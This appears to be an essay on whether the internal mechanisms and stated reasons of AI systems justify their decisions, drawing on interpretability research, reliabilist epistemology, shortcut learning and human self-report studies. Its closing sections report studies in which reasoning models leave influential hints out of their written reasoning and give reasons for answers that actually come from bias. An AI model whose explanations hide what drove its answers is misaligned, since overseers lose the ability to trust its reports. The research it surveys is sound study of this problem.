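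*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) comes closer to this design. Earlier work had found that some models give up points in a game to avoid an option described as painful, and that the trade-off depends on how intense the pain is. The study located activity from which a probe could decode whether an option was painful or pleasant and how intense it was. It then tested where changing the activity shifted the choice.

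Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams can be incomplete. In another of their cases, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking him about chest pain. Its features for heart failure received input from the breathlessness and swelling, but its features for reduced blood flow to the heart received only weak input from any listed symptom. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model took into account how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They don't say how much of its diagnostic behaviour the diagrams explain.

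They also traced how the model either answers a question or declines to answer. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport pushed the output toward naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, and the model produced an apology. For Michael Jordan, features for a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the output was basketball. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. This is good evidence that one influence can outweigh another inside the model. But as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the changes had to be much stronger than normal activity, which suggests that these features are only part of the mechanism.

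### Many small rules for one sum

Some tasks are harder to trace. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token. They patched in activity from other sums to find which parts of the model mattered. When they kept only those parts and set the rest to average activity, the model retained 96% of a score for how strongly it favoured the correct answer. They used only sums that the model got right, so the 96% is weak evidence about its mistakes.

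A few attention heads carried the numbers and the minus sign to the last token, and a probe could read the answer there from layer 16 onward. Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do the arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like this, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

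The rules work together by adding to the same scores. A model turns its scores into probabilities so that the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. Suppose one rule adds 2 points to every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 2 to every number from 140 to 160. The correct answer, 158, gets 6 points, while 148, 155 and 168 each get 4. The odds are then about 7 to 1 for 158 over each of the others, although no rule adds points to 158 alone. Converted to base-10 logarithms, each rule's 2 points are a weight of about 0.87, nearly the same as the weight of the previous clot in the hospital example.

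Deleting all the neurons for one kind of rule reduced accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules fitted the sum, reduced accuracy almost to zero. More rules applied to the sums that Llama3-8B got wrong than to the sums it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

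*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that such neurons in three Llama models mostly follow the same rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code, though less so for division. But a model can use more than rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, found that language models also add partly by rotation, much like the small network that learned sums modulo 113. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise allows that one model may use both heuristics and exact calculation, and says its methods can't rule out exact calculation.

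### Whether a bag of heuristics weighs

A bag of heuristics can be a single mechanism that weighs, even if its rules are unrelated, because they all add to the same scores. The model usually gives the answer with the highest total, so several rules can outweigh one. The scoring sheet works in the same way, except that somebody designed it.

The bag weighs the outputs of its rules, which don't always correspond to facts about the world. In a model that assesses patients for blood clots, one rule might respond to the words "previous clot" and another to "normal heart rate". Adding their outputs would then weigh the two facts. To discount the heart rate of a patient on a beta-blocker, the bag would need another rule that responds to the combination. Such a rule is possible, since many of the arithmetic neurons respond to a combination of two numbers. But a model that relied entirely on such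 rules would make mistakes on combinations that no rule covered.

A model might also use different rules for different cases instead of weighing the facts against each other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers usually look for one circuit per task and so assume that a model handles every example in the same way. It reports that a circuit for one version of a task can work poorly on another. If a model used one rule for patients with a previous clot and another for everyone else, its decisions could fit a weighted sum fairly well even though nothing inside it compared the facts.

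Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by testing whether the influences add. If they do, two weak rules in favour of treatment should together outweigh a stronger one against it. If only the strongest signal counts, as *Where Knowledge Collides* suggests for conflicting memories, the stronger rule will decide the answer. Nikankin and colleagues' results favour adding, at least for arithmetic, because removing a whole kind of rule left most answers intact.

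### Backup parts and counterweights

Ablation can miss parts that do nothing important until others fail. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A few heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and when researchers delete them, backup heads take over some of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked the model's heads by how much deleting each one alone mattered. This ranking scored 0.60 at identifying eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the main heads were deleted raised the score to 0.94.

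Other parts can also reduce the effect of a deletion by suppressing the answer less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured both effects in the larger GPT-2 XL. After ten heads were deleted, the remaining parts restored 0.97 points of the lost score. Parts that increased their support for the answer contributed 0.51 of those points, and most of the rest came from heads that normally suppress the answer but did so less after the deletion.

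*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that when part of a model is deleted, much of the apparent repair is opposition that was already there. Suppose a main head adds 5 points to an answer and another head subtracts 2 in response. Deleting the main head removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, as if something had repaired the other 2. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule were counterweights of this kind. The paper also shows that setting a part to zero can push it far outside its normal range.

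This complicates the search for weighing. A head that makes "start the drug" less likely might do so because of evidence against a clot, such as the fever. It might instead lower the probability of any answer that has strong support, whatever the facts are. Deleting the head would make "start" more likely in either case. To tell which, researchers would have to add and remove the fever while keeping the support for "start" constant, and see whether the head's output changed.

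### Several explanations for the same behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests. So an explanation that passes those tests may not be the only one that does.

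Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a less troubling form of the problem in five Pythia language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". An automated method found 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches with similar words, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most of the circuits were enough to produce at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

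When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the parts they have selected, including connections outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which makes some published figures for how much a circuit explains hard to interpret.

Two different circuits may therefore weigh information in the same way, because weighing is a matter of how much each piece of information shifts the decision and whether the shifts add up. Kawada and Kellis's results suggest that a description of these shifts can apply more widely than a list of parts. Their equation described all nine models in the arithmetic tests, but the layers that mattered in Llama were not the ones that mattered in Qwen. The route the information took also changed with the task. When the answer was a list of numbers that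 solved a set of equations, blocking the original report removed only 2.5% of its effect in Llama, because the model could read later copies of the numbers instead.

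## Whether the mechanism explains why some decisions are sound and others are not

If researchers knew every part of a system that weighs information, and how much each fact counted, they could explain why it recommended a drug for one patient and not for another. They might still be unable to explain why one recommendation was sound and the other wasn't, because the same mechanism can produce both sound and unsound recommendations. For example, Llama3-8B added up the scores from its rules of thumb whether it got an arithmetic problem right or wrong.

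### One scoring sheet in two places

The scoring sheet is a good test case because its mechanism is known. Half of the breathless patients at the hospital have a clot, so the log-odds start at zero. A patient with all four facts scores 0.8, above the sheet's threshold of zero.

Now suppose a clinic for people who have already had a clot uses the sheet. Half of its breathless patients also have a new clot, and three of the four facts are as informative as before. But everybody at the clinic has had a previous clot, so that fact no longer helps separate patients with a new clot from those without one. Its true weight there is log₁₀ (1/1), which is 0.

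| Fact | Weight on the sheet | True weight at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous clot | +0.9 | 0 |
| Swollen, painful leg | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Normal heart rate | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fever | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Probability of a clot | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The sheet still gives this patient a probability of 0.86, though the true figure is 0.44. Nothing in the sheet has changed, and every fact the nurse entered is correct.

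If an absent fact adds nothing, the lowest total anyone at the clinic can get is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.1, so the sheet recommends the drug for everybody, not just this patient. Some of these recommendations are right. A patient with a swollen leg, a fast pulse and no fever has a true total of 0.7 and probably has a clot. But the sheet would have recommended the drug even without the swollen leg, so its correct recommendation was still unsound.

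Whether the sheet's decisions are sound therefore depends partly on its mechanism and partly on how the facts relate to clots in the place where people use the sheet. The best-known philosophical theory of justified belief includes the same two factors.

### Reliabilism

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He noticed that the processes we criticise, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who has good grounds for believing two things that together imply a third. He believes the third only because he hopes it is true. Although he has all the grounds he needs, his belief isn't justified, because those grounds didn't produce it.

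The believer doesn't need to understand why the process works. David Armstrong, who held a similar view of knowledge, compared a reliable belief to the reading on a good thermometer.

Reasoning starts from other beliefs, so Goldman requires that those beliefs be justified and that the process usually lead to a true conclusion when they are true. If the nurse had ticked the wrong boxes, the sheet could fail even though its method was reliable. At the clinic the ticks are all correct, but the step from the ticks to the conclusion has become unreliable. The sheet classifies every patient there as having a clot, and half of them do, so it is right half the time. Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it has to be above half.

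### How finely to describe the process

A particular belief comes from a chain of events that happens only once, and a single event has no success rate. To call it reliable, we have to say what kind of process it was. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She is using her eyesight. She may also be judging the species from the shape of a leaf, and she is classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. All these descriptions are true, but they refer to kinds of process with very different success rates. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism has no implications for particular beliefs until it includes a principled way to choose among these kinds, and they think reliabilists are unlikely to find one.

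The same difficulty arises for language models. In Heston and Hwang's study, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the Geneva score more often with one wording of the prompt than with another. If agreement with the score were the goal, the reliability behind a single answer could be the model's average over both wordings, its rate for the wording used, or its rate for patients with exactly the same findings. If we keep narrowing the description, it eventually fits only that one answer. The success rate is then either 100% or 0%, so calling the answer justified means only that it is true.

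Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes to let psychology determine the relevant process, which is the exact step-by-step procedure that produced the belief, together with the settings under which it ran. For example, looking up a table, adding repeatedly and using the method children learn at school are three different procedures for multiplying, even when they give the same answers. The settings are variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way across many inputs, such as the brightness of the light or the person's attentiveness. They also include the weights that the visual system gives to different cues when it estimates distance.

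Lyons keeps the descriptions from becoming too narrow by asking what would happen if part of the system were missing. Presumably no injury could remove someone's ability to recognise dogs by sight without also affecting their ability to recognise cats, so the two are one process.

If Lyons is right, mechanisms matter a great deal, because we can't say which process produced an answer without knowing the procedure. Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model recited a memorised text or applied a general rule. Researchers can run Lyons's test on a network by deleting parts of it, but the result may be unclear. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted one kind of arithmetic rule, the model still got right most of the sums that the rule applied to, so it is hard to say whether its arithmetic is one process or several.

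Goldman has a different reply. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique each time. He can tell that her technique is reliable even though he can't describe how she grips the ball or picks an angle. We could likewise judge a model by its record. But Geraldine's record comes from one gym, and Henry would need to know more about her technique to predict how she would do outdoors in a strong wind.

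Neither reply explains what goes wrong at the clinic. The sheet's procedure and weights are the same there as at the hospital, so by Lyons's standard it is the same process. Lyons says reliability also depends on the environment but deliberately leaves open which environment counts.

### Deceived thinkers and normal conditions

Stewart Cohen and others raised a problem for reliabilism in the 1980s. Imagine people whose experiences are exactly like ours, except that an evil demon produces them and the objects they seem to see don't exist. They reason as carefully as we do, but their beliefs about their surroundings are false. Reliabilism seems to imply that these beliefs are unjustified, because such reasoning is unreliable in that environment, yet many people feel the victims are as justified as we are.

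Juan Comesaña replies that "reliable" can mean reliable in our world or reliable in theirs. The victims' beliefs are justified in the first sense and unjustified in the second. Others accept that the beliefs are unjustified but say nobody could blame the victims for holding them.

*Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* compares the demon's world with a familiar problem in machine learning. Good results in training are evidence of good results later only if the later cases resemble the training cases. When they don't, the network does the same calculations but may get the wrong answers. The essay concludes that this is no objection to reliabilism, since we shouldn't expect a process to work in a world so different from the one it suits.

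That seems a reasonable way to talk about reliability, but it does little to help patients at the clinic, who need the sheet to work where they are. The clinic also differs from the demon's world, because the demon's victims cannot discover the deception, whereas a doctor who moved to the clinic would soon notice that all her patients had had a clot before. If she understood why that fact used to matter, she would stop counting it. The nurse's completed forms contain the same evidence, but the sheet has no step for comparing them.

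Another approach is to judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. For Jarrett Leplin, a method is reliable if it would never produce false beliefs in such conditions. The sheet doesn't meet this standard even at the hospital, where some patients with all four facts have no clot. It could meet the standard only if we took its output to be the probability of a clot rather than the claim that there is one. Peter Graham connects normal conditions with a process's function. For example, the normal conditions for a heart are those in which it does its job of pumping blood.

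For a trained network, the obvious candidate for normal conditions is the kind of data it learned from. This is hard to apply to a language model, whose training text includes medical journals, fiction and jokes. It also means that a network can count as reliable when it relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, because it may do very well while that pattern holds.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

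Researchers call this shortcut learning. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported a well-known case in neural networks they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The images came from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets scored 0.93 on new images from the same two places, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

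The networks could evidently detect where an image came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, it was right more than 99.9% of the time, relying partly on metal markers that technicians had placed in the corner of the picture. Recognising a Mount Sinai image is a good way to predict pneumonia in a collection like this one, even without any information from the lungs.

Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each of the two original places. When the rates were equal, a network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two places. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one place as in the other, the network did better on new images from the two places, but not on images from Indiana.

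*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that relying on a model that uses the wrong features builds luck into how a person forms beliefs, however often the model is right. Such a model provides statistical evidence but not knowledge. The paper adds that the background statistics of a subject can almost guarantee a high success rate. Pneumonia appears in about 1% of the NIH images, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right about 99% of the time.

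*Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes measuring the problem by a model's "justification deficit", the degree to which its confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy didn't guarantee a low deficit, and standard training often improved prediction while increasing the deficit.

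This would be a useful warning sign, but a causally irrelevant feature can still be good evidence. A falling barometer doesn't cause rain, but it does indicate that rain is coming. The measure could also miss the problem at the clinic. A previous clot is causally relevant because it can help cause another, but it doesn't distinguish between patients who have all had one. A cue is safe to use if its connection with the outcome will hold where people use the system, and its causal role is only a guide to whether it will.

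Finding the mechanism can reveal that a right answer came from the wrong cue. Zech and colleagues could tell that something was wrong without knowing the mechanism, because the score was lower on the Indiana images. But the lower score could have had many causes, such as different patients or equipment. They identified a specific cause from evidence that networks pick up the source of an image, together with the experiment on pneumonia rates.

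Knowing the mechanism can also help people predict a failure before they test the system in a new place. Someone who knows that the sheet adds 0.9 for a previous clot, and that everyone at the clinic has had one, can predict that it will recommend the drug for every patient. Knowing only that it did well at the hospital wouldn't be enough to predict this. The mechanism also suggests the repair, which is to set that weight to zero.

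### Proofs that a computer can check

We can verify some kinds of results without knowing anything about the system that produced them. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with hundreds of other mathematical results. The conjecture implies that, for many problems like finding the best arrangement of many items, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

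The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof against fixed rules. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently nobody yet understood this proof or almost any of the others. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, told him this one felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

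A proof that passes a proof checker is correct even if the model found it by luck. Suppose a program writes a hundred proofs, 99 of which contain a mistake. The program is very unreliable, but people who believe only the proof that passes the checker form their belief very reliably. A reliabilist can say that the process that forms the belief includes the checker.

The other results in the release show why the check matters. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, the same unreleased model produced all the manuscripts, but not all have a Lean version. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of those without one "could have issues". A mathematician can therefore rely on a proof because it passed the checker, but not because of which model wrote it.

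Mathematicians can rely on a proof that nobody understands, but somebody has to understand the statement it proves. The newsletter *The AI Architect* explains that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Someone therefore has to check what the formal statement means, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out about another OpenAI result. If the statement differed slightly from the conjecture, the proof would be a correct proof of something else.

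### Decisions without a checker

No program can check the decision to start a blood thinner in this way. A later scan shows whether the patient had a clot, but not whether starting the drug was sound, because a sound decision can turn out wrong. We need results from many patients to judge that. Suppose staff at the clinic scan ten people to whom the sheet gave a 0.86 probability of a clot. If that figure were right, the chance of finding five clots or fewer would be less than one in a hundred. At the true probability of 0.44, the chance would be about three in four. A few scans could therefore reveal the problem, though by then some patients might have taken a drug they didn't need.

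Outcomes alone can't show whether some decisions are sound. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, discuss an algorithm that decides which patients receive donated organs. Records of who lived longer can't show whether the distribution was fair. Babic and colleagues think that showing this requires good moral reasons for the pattern of benefits and harms, which an explanation of the algorithm's inner workings wouldn't supply. They compare this with an appeal court, which looks for legal errors in a decision and doesn't try to find out what actually motivated the trial judge.

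They argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because trials had shown it was safe and effective. To show that understanding isn't sufficient, they imagine a simple, open rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car, and anyone who understood this rule would trust it less.

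This example also supports examining the mechanism. The penalty is obvious to anyone who reads the rule, but it would be very hard to find in the results, because few patients drive red sports cars and hospitals have no reason to record who does. An appeal court would also miss it if the written reasons for each decision mentioned only medical facts. Understanding the rule doesn't make it trustworthy, but it would let people discover the penalty.

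### When people may trust a system they can't see into

Computational reliabilism applies Goldman's idea to computer systems whose workings are too complicated for anyone to follow. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that people are justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning it tends to give correct results across a suitable range of cases. They can recognise a reliable system by evidence from outside it, such as how well it performs in technical tests, whether its design draws on sound scientific knowledge, and whether its results survive debate among researchers. There can also be evidence that a system is unreliable, as with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers had tested its software poorly and left operators with cryptic error messages.

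Durán argues that good test results aren't enough to justify believing a system's conclusions. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by police from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954, where 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it hadn't merely memorised the photos. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was given only photos of faces.

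Durán adds that knowing which facial traits the network used wouldn't justify its outputs. This is true, but knowing the traits could give a critic a reason to reject the outputs. One of the traits was the curvature of the mouth. If the people in one group of photos were smiling more often, the network could have separated the groups by a difference that had nothing to do with crime.

A system can be reliable without its users having any reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes Laurence BonJour's character Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified. Amia Srinivasan describes a case in which Nour leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist,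 though she can't say what he did to show it. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Many people think her belief is justified.

Even if Nour is justified, a hospital choosing a system can't rely on a feeling that it is right. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, say that responsible users need reasons for thinking a system reliable. Those reasons must come from outside the system. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. She ends up confident that the gauge is accurate without ever having checked the tank. Someone who tests a language model only by asking it whether its answers are correct risks making the same mistake.

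Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the system and its user together. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may take this as certain, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They think the required success rate should rise with the stakes, so a police officer searching a suspected bomb laboratory needs a better radiation map than someone who would lose little from a mistake.

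Most users can't assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) similarly proposes authorising AI systems by their tested performance, without waiting for an explanation of their internals. Because a model can be good at one task and bad at a closely related one, the paper would tie each authorisation to a specific use, so approval for the hospital wouldn't cover the clinic. It would also require monitoring after release and allow the authorisation to be withdrawn.

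But someone has to decide which differences between two places are large enough to require a new test. The clinic might also have newer beds and older nurses, and neither would affect the sheet. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want developers to describe to certifiers a system's main parts, how they work together and where problems are likely, which is far less than a complete account of the mechanism. For the scoring sheet, it would be enough to list the four weights and explain that each one assumes a fact is more common, or less common, among patients with a clot than among patients without one.

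## Whether the reasons a system gives show how it decided

Nobody can list the weights a doctor gives to different facts, as the designer of a scoring sheet can, so people ask her for her reasons. If she explains that the previous clot mattered more than the normal heart rate, they usually conclude that she understood both facts and decided because of them. Courts use much the same method to learn how patients weigh information. Language models also give fluent reasons for what they recommend. But a person or a model can give an excellent reason that had no influence on the decision, and psychologists have found that people do this surprisingly often.

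### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

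In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all of them could still remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

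Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause such responses. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

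| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so were the outsiders. Everybody knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent, so a reader could report this influence correctly without knowing anything about her own thinking.

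These correlations are less precise than they look, because each compares averages for only five details. They also can't show how well any one reader knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

The reports may also have been less mistaken than they seem. As Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge, people may have been right that something else influenced them more. About half of the students who gave the related answer would have given it without the word pairs, since 10% of students gave it without seeing them. Even a student whose answer was changed by the word pairs might not have thought of Tide if her mother had never used it.

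*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about self-knowledge confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper could know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of her self-knowledge, but it doesn't make her explanation more useful to someone who wants to know what influenced her decision. If a doctor's choice depends on which fact she read last, her patients have good reason to care, even if she can describe her thoughts accurately.

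### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch mistaken explanations in individual people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

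Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when those they mentioned afterwards are included. Their reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some of these reasons can't have been why they chose, because they referred to something only the rejected face had, such as dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when somebody praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar result from Singapore, where people noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time.

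Poor memory doesn't seem to fully explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) secretly changed people's ratings of faces by three points out of ten. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3% of the time. Paying closer attention may help people notice a good deal more. According to *A first person access*, people noticed 80% of swaps when an expert interviewer had helped them describe their choice.

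A more serious criticism is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped their choice in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the swaps, participants correctly picked out 84%, including most of those they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't report.

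Ten of these participants had never objected to a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. The results were less clear in a second group of 23 people, who saw black-and-white faces. They later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, although their pupils had widened too. It is also easier to suspect a mistake when a computer shows the picture than when the card is in one's own hand, so we can't tell how many of Johansson and colleagues' participants had noticed the swaps.

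This criticism suggests that people are better at knowing what they chose than they first seemed. Eight of the ten who never objected told Grassi and colleagues that they had simply given reasons for the wrong pictures. But if people can fluently explain a choice they know they didn't make, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how somebody decided.

### People who know their own weights

People are much better at reporting how much they cared about things they were deliberately comparing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. The homes varied in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that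 best fitted the choices people had made.

The average correlation for each person was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these people. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

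Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for correctly working out the weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that the choosers were not just inferring their weights from their choices or from common beliefs about what people want in a home.

The result is compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them only about the attributes on a list. The shoppers had no warning, and they weren't trying to take the position of the stockings into account. Likewise, a doctor may be able to say roughly how she weighed a fever against a swollen leg without realising that the order in which she read them had influenced her.

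### A schoolbook explanation for a different calculation

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Children learn this method at school, and the model's training text presumably contains many descriptions of it. Nothing in that text describes the calculation the model developed during training. The model therefore seems to have learned separately to add and to explain addition. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people use shared theories to explain their own behaviour.

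The explanation doesn't describe what the model did, but it correctly shows that 36 and 59 make 95. Similarly, a person who knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 might explain it by adding up eight sevens. In both cases we can use the explanation to check the answer, but we would be wrong to conclude that the person or the model had calculated it that way.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. However, companies train reasoning models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so what these models write can affect the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

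One way to test faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

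Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 have given very different results. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. They suggest that ordinary models may be less faithful partly because of reward models, which score answers during training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The result depends so much on the hint and the task that a single percentage is a poor measure of how faithful a model is. All of these figures come from models released by early 2025, so they may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

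*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. In response to ordinary questions, models produced justifications for answers that came from a systematic bias. For instance, a model that tends to answer yes might produce reasons why one river is longer than another and, when asked the reverse in a separate conversation, produce reasons for that too. Reasoning models did this less than others, but still did it.

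Leaving out a reason differs from giving a false one. Suppose somebody adds a remark to the invented patient's notes saying that a senior doctor suspects a chest infection, and this remark has a weight of −1.0 in a model's decision. The other four facts keep their weights from the scoring sheet.

| What the model takes into account | Total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts and the remark | −0.2 | Wait |
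| Four facts without the remark | +0.8 | Start the drug |
| Previous clot, swollen leg and the remark | +0.6 | Start the drug |

The model recommends waiting and explains that the heart rate is normal and the patient has a fever. A test with hints would count this explanation as unfaithful, since removing the remark reverses the recommendation. But removing the heart rate and the fever also reverses it. Both stated reasons affected the decision, and the explanation is flawed because it omits the remark, which was the largest influence against the drug.

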